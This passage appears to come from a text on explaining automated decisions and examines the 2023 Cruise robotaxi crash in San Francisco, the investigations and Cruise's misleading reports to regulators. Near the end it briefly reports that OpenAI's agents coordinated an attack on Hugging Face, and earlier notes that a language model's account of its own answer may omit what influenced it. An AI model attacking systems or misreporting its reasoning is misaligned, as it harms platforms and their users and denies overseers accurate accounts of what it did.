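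Another advisory body has replaced the Participation Council. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), welfare clients or their organisations hold at least six of its up to twelve seats. Such a council could do more if the city had to give it error rates for each group before a pilot begins and answer its objections in public. Eva depends on this oversight because she can't choose another welfare office.

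## A pedestrian struck by a driverless car

A pedestrian may have no dealings with the company whose driverless car passes her, unlike a welfare applicant, who has at least dealt with the city that screens her. On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries.

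Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out to protect business secrets. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and draws harsher conclusions about the taxi's design.

### From the first collision to the final stop

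The taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. The table counts seconds from the moment the taxi hit her.

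| Seconds | The woman | The taxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Steps onto the crossing | About 5.5 mph, speeding up |
| −5.3 | Leaves the taxi's lane | About 13.5 mph, speeding up |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | Lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph, 21.5 feet away |
| −0.25 | Lies in the taxi's lane | 19.1 mph, software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
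| 1.78 | Lies under the taxi | Stops |
| 1.83 | Lies under the taxi | Starts moving again |
| 8.8 | Lies under the taxi | Stops for good |

The taxi sped up while the woman was crossing its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing.

The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. After the collision, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead.

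Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if the software had commanded braking as she landed in its lane. The command came about half a second too late. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact.

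Exponent is more convincing about human drivers. It estimated that they take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than another second to stop, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But Koopman notes that companies promote driverless cars partly for their fast reactions, which makes a human driver a lenient standard for the taxi.

### Why the taxi moved again

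In Exponent's comparison, the taxi fares much less well against human drivers after the impact. An alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would have got out to look.

The taxi's software chose its response to a collision based partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal impact like this one should have triggered an emergency stop. For what it classified as a less severe side impact, the software looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

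Just before the impact, the taxi's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. They detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

The software's error about her position led to the dragging. The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent ruled this out as the cause because, after a collision, the software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

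A second error, a mislabelled lane edge on the taxi's digital map, contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to pull over. With a correct map, it might well have stayed where it was despite the first error.

Instead, the taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but didn't identify or track them. Her body resisted the movement and made a wheel slip. The software treated the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction and stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

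Exponent calls the taxi's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the second movement. Koopman points to an earlier cause, a design that let the taxi move after a possible collision with a pedestrian without human confirmation. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for the staff's confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

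Both explanations are true, but they lead to different repairs. Better tracking and a corrected map would prevent this sequence of events, while a rule to wait would also help with errors nobody has found yet. As with Ben's loan, whoever provides the explanation has a stake in which one is chosen. Cruise had asked Exponent for a technical cause, and the investigation's scope did not include Cruise's wider safety systems and culture.

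### Logs, cameras and an outside investigator

Exponent synchronized nine camera views with the taxi's data. The logs recorded a side impact, but the cameras showed the front bumper hitting the woman. Exponent traced the discrepancy to the position the software had recorded for her just before the impact. Wheel data showed when the taxi slipped, and stopping-distance calculations showed when it would have had to brake.

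Exponent also inspected the taxi and its maintenance records for a simpler cause, such as a broken sensor. Technicians had recalibrated the right front camera that morning, and their tests showed the problem was fixed. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had apparently worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for this situation.

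A heat map would have been a poor substitute. It might have shown which parts of an image led the software to recognise a pedestrian, drawing attention to a failure that didn't cause the dragging. It wouldn't have shown the mistake on the map or the rule for choosing between an emergency stop and pulling over.

A report written by the taxi's own software might have been worse. "Side impact detected, pulling over to a safe place" would have accurately described how the software chose its response, but it would have left out the woman under the taxi. The cameras exposed this mistake because they recorded the street independently of the software's conclusions. The logs were also made during the accident, before anyone had a reason to justify what the taxi had done. A language model's account of its own answer may leave out what influenced it, and there is usually neither an independent record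 nor one made at the time to check it against.

The investigation had limits too. Exponent was independent of the engineers who built the taxi, but Cruise paid it, gave it documents and made the software it used to view the data. Exponent also didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving software. Outsiders can't check the blacked-out passages, although Koopman's criticism shows that they could do a lot with the rest.

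Accidents are also easier to reconstruct than many AI decisions. A camera can show whether a car hit someone, but not whether CK was likely to pay her phone bill.

### The account that left out the dragging

The first misleading account came from early news reports, which blamed the taxi and didn't mention the Nissan. The fire department's statement didn't mention it either. Cruise's leaders had a video of the Nissan hitting the woman, and they concentrated on correcting the story. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a line for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team didn't yet know that the taxi had moved again.

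At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director, Matt Wood, told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Senior leaders discussed this at a meeting that began at 6:45 and decided not to change the public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop, and showed them a video that ended at about the moment of impact. CNBC and ABC News published versions of the claim. The public apparently first learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician.

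Cruise meant to tell regulators more by showing them a 45-second video of the whole accident, letting it "speak for itself" and answering questions. At a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Wood's internet connection kept failing and the officials didn't see the whole video clearly. Cruise's staff had prepared an answer about the second movement, but nobody asked about it and they didn't bring it up.

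Even with a good connection, regulators might have missed the dragging in the video. It was silent and showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in only one. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president who helped show the video to the mayor's transport adviser, said she noticed the taxi move again but not that it was dragging the woman. Regulators needed a sentence telling them what to look for, just as April needs one to understand her heat map.

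Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after the crash. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging drafted the report, and a lawyer who did know suggested changes. In his ten-day report, the paralegal gave the same account and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after consulting GM.

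California's regulators had similar complaints. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee described the accident by phone on 3 October without mentioning the second movement, and the commission didn't get a full account for 15 days. Cruise employees said the commission had declined an offer to see the video. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen a video that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video. A forensic review couldn't settle which video the department saw, so the record of how Cruise had explained the taxi's movements was much worse than the record of the movements themselves.

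### The penalties

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

Cruise was later fined for what it had reported, not for injuring the woman. The Public Utilities Commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). In September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. In November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement, and prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

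The criminal case casts doubt on part of Quinn Emanuel's report. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepts responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial, so this doesn't prove what any employee intended. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Its report is better evidence of what people at Cruise knew, which the firm could check against their messages, than of why they kept quiet.

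### What a pedestrian can use in the moment

A pedestrian has a second or two to decide whether to step into the road, so any explanation must be simple enough to read at a glance. The most basic information is that the car has no driver, so she knows not to rely on eye contact or a wave.

A display on the car could also show that it has detected her or is about to stop. The Cruise accident is no evidence for or against such displays, because the woman had safely crossed the taxi's lane before a human driver hit her. No display could have helped her once she was lying in front of the taxi. But the accident suggests three ways a display could mislead people.

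An accurate message may lead a pedestrian to infer too much. The taxi's software had been tracking the woman for about 30 seconds when she stepped onto the crossing, so a light meaning "pedestrian detected" would have been accurate. But she might have taken it as a sign that the taxi would slow down, when it was speeding up.

A display can also show people only what the software has inferred. After the impact, a message that the taxi was pulling over for safety would have matched the software's plan but misled onlookers about what was happening.

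Finally, a driverless car's signal that it is safe to cross does not account for other traffic. Even if the taxi had stopped to let the woman pass, the Nissan could still have hit her in the next lane. A display showing only the taxi's own movements, such as "stopping", would be less likely to imply that the next lane was safe than one showing an instruction to walk.

Experiments on displays therefore need to include some incorrect displays and some streets with other cars. If the display is always right and the road is otherwise empty, people who follow it blindly will do as well as people who check the traffic. Researchers should also compare the display with a car that simply slows down early, since pedestrians already know what that means.

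People near an accident need a way to reach someone who can control the car. First responders in San Francisco could talk to Cruise's remote staff and repeatedly told them to keep the taxi still, but by then it had made its final stop. An onlooker who noticed the woman's legs while the taxi was dragging her would have had only seven seconds to stop it, too little time for a phone call.

### What people can learn afterwards

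IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard from the engineering organisation IEEE, treats bystanders and accident investigators as separate audiences. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels of transparency for each audience, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues, who explain the earlier draft, add a level 0 for no transparency. Level 1 covers measures one would expect in a well-designed current system.

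The draft's levels for bystanders start with a system identifying itself and go on to warnings about data collection. They would help a pedestrian recognise a driverless taxi, much as a notice on a form would alert Amsterdam's welfare applicants to screening, but they wouldn't explain why one had hit her.

Investigators need far more. Winfield and colleagues describe a range of accidents, from those whose causes nobody can discover to those with a very detailed timeline. They consider a recorder like an aircraft's "black box" essential, and ideally want details of the system's internal decisions as well as the events around it. Exponent had both kinds of record and needed both to discover that the software had misjudged where the woman was.

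The draft's definition of transparency also covers the company's conduct. The information can come from the system or its designers, but it has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what happened and meaningful to the person who receives it. Cruise's statement about a complete stop was false, and its video was hard to understand without help, so the public would have been misinformed even if the taxi had had a perfect recorder.

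Reconstructing events from records can also help people affected by software agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The investigation gave people who had never used OpenAI's agents an account of how those agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As with Cruise, however, it depended on access to records held by the company under investigation.

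Bystanders usually can't demand such access. The public saw Exponent's findings because Cruise's board chose to release them with the law firm's otherwise confidential report. That was three months after the state suspended Cruise's permits. A more reliable arrangement would require companies to preserve the records of any serious accident, give them to an investigator they don't pay, and publish the findings in words the injured person can understand.
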